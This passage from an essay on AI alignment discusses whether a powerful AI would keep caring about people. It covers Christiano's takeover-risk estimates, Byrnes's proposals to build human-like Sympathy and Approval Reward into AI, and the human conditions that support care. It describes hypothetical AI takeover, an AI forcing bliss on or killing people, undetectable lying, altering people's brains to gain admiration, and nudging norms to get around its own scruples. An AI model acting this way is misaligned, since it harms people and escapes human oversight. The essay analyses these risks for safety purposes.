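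Oliver Habryka, who took Soares's side, expected an AI's kindness to change beyond recognition as it came to understand the world better. He compared this with people who once cared what the gods wanted. Their descendants stopped caring because they no longer thought "gods" described anything real, not because they had become callous. An AI might similarly decide that "what existing humans want" doesn't describe anything real. But the gods don't exist, and an AI won't discover the same about humans. Habryka's comparison works better against the idea that people have definite preferences, since preferences can be vague and contradictory. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, answered that most people, however long they reflected, would probably still want to spare someone who didn't want to die.

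Christiano's claim was about how an AI that had already escaped human control would treat people, and slight kindness wouldn't stop an AI from taking control. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes his September 2026 warning that "most people could die". In November, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview from the same month, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1, and higher if developers went ahead at full speed. These warnings are consistent with what he told Soares, but they show that he takes little comfort from it.

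### Copying the human drives on purpose

In 2026 Byrnes considered what would happen if engineers deliberately built versions of Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward into an AI that learned as the human brain does. No such AI exists yet, and today's leading systems work differently. He started from the premise that if people can bring about a good future, a sufficiently human-like AI presumably can too.

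He wouldn't copy everything. An engineer could permanently set the circuit's friend-or-enemy signal to "friend", which would remove spite. But people read others' feelings partly by briefly having those feelings themselves, so an AI that could never feel spite might fail to recognise it in people.

Byrnes expects that the AI would have the wrong moral circle, among other problems. It might be as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria, or care so much about teddy bears that it gives them resources people need. Engineers could build good detectors for faces and voices, but in humans those are only the beginning. An AI with Sympathy Reward would also share the human incentive to ignore suffering. Byrnes would tune the AI to care about people specifically and let animals benefit from whatever concern people have for them. This is nearly the opposite of Sutskever's proposal. It avoids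 the problem Patel raises about numbers, but it leaves hens dependent on human concern, which hasn't protected them so far.

A second danger comes from sympathy that works as intended. Sympathy Reward by itself makes an agent care about how others feel, but not about what they choose. Byrnes thinks a powerful AI with this drive alone might strap everyone to tables and keep them on heroin drips. It might even kill us all and fill the universe with whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure. Sutskever's warning about single-minded care seems to fit this case well.

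Most people would never force bliss on their friends. Byrnes credits much of this restraint to Approval Reward, which leads people to take pride in respecting others' wishes and following shared norms. An AI would therefore need a workable balance of sympathy and Approval Reward, since its sympathy could be strong enough to override everything else or too weak to have any effect. There should be a useful range in between, but Byrnes doesn't know where it lies. He also worries that an AI could slowly get around its own scruples by nudging people's norms until they welcomed the bliss. But an AI that could plan that far ahead might notice what it was doing and disapprove.

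He is least sure whether Approval Reward would survive extreme power, and argues both sides. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures being caught and feels ashamed. A superintelligence could devise lies that nobody could detect, so it might never picture being caught. If it simply wanted admiration, it could alter people's brains to make them admire it.

But people also want to live up to standards when nobody can reward them for it. Some care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon hero, whom they can't brainwash into approving. Byrnes notices that he worries about lying even when the other person wouldn't much mind, and is hardly bothered by annoying people when he is sure he's right. This suggests that he is honest more out of pride than fear of exposure. Pride may still depend on occasional contact with people who can object, though, and he grants that people often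 go astray without such contact.

Byrnes gives Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades, as an example of someone who stayed sane and fairly humble in power. Lee isn't a strong example, because his government held opponents for years without trial, and he still had to win elections and keep foreign investors happy. Byrnes concludes that some people's virtues would survive great power, but that such virtues appear only under certain conditions.

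Those conditions probably include the source of the pride. An AI that wanted one particular person's approval would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because seeming honest earns approval immediately. Byrnes would rather start with an AI that innately dislikes confusion and enjoys understanding. He thinks these traits can grow into pride in telling the truth, as he believes they did in him. This is his favourite plan, though he expects it to fail and admits that nobody would design something so roundabout without the human example.

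### Human conditions that an AI may lack

Byrnes warns that human drives have always operated in people who grew up in human bodies, among other humans and at human speed. The same drives might lead to different behaviour under other conditions.

| Human condition | How it may support care | How an AI may differ |
|---|---|---|
| A body that can suffer | People can use their own pain and fear to understand other people's | It may have no feelings, or none like ours |
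| Similar minds | A person's model of herself also works fairly well for others | Its model of itself may tell it little about people |
| A long upbringing | Children depend for years on adults who can praise and correct them | Its training may reward very different things |
| The risk of becoming weak | Anyone may need the norms that protect the sick and old | It may never expect to need them |
| Rough equality | Other people can refuse, retaliate or expose a wrong | It may be able to win any conflict |

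Some of these conditions may matter less than they seem to. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues studied 12 people born unable to feel pain. The participants judged the pain in other people's faces about as well as anyone else, but tended to underestimate the pain of an injury when they couldn't see or hear the victim's reaction. People can evidently recognise a kind of suffering they have never felt, though these participants knew grief and fear and had grown up in families.

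AI systems may also get part of an upbringing from human writing. The text they are trained on contains more moral arguments than any child encounters and many descriptions of kindness, but also arguments for slavery. The child studies suggest that children's views about who deserves help depend a good deal on the people they grow up among, so an AI's concern for others might depend just as much on which behaviour its developers reward.

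The loss of rough equality would be the hardest to make up for. Among humans, concern has been least reliable where people had great power over strangers and profited from them, and a superintelligence might be in that position towards everyone. Developers can't safely test how it would behave in that position, because they can only run tests while they still have power over the system. Similarly, how people share a windfall in public is a poor guide to what they do with earned money in secret, as Cherry's experiment with American students showed.
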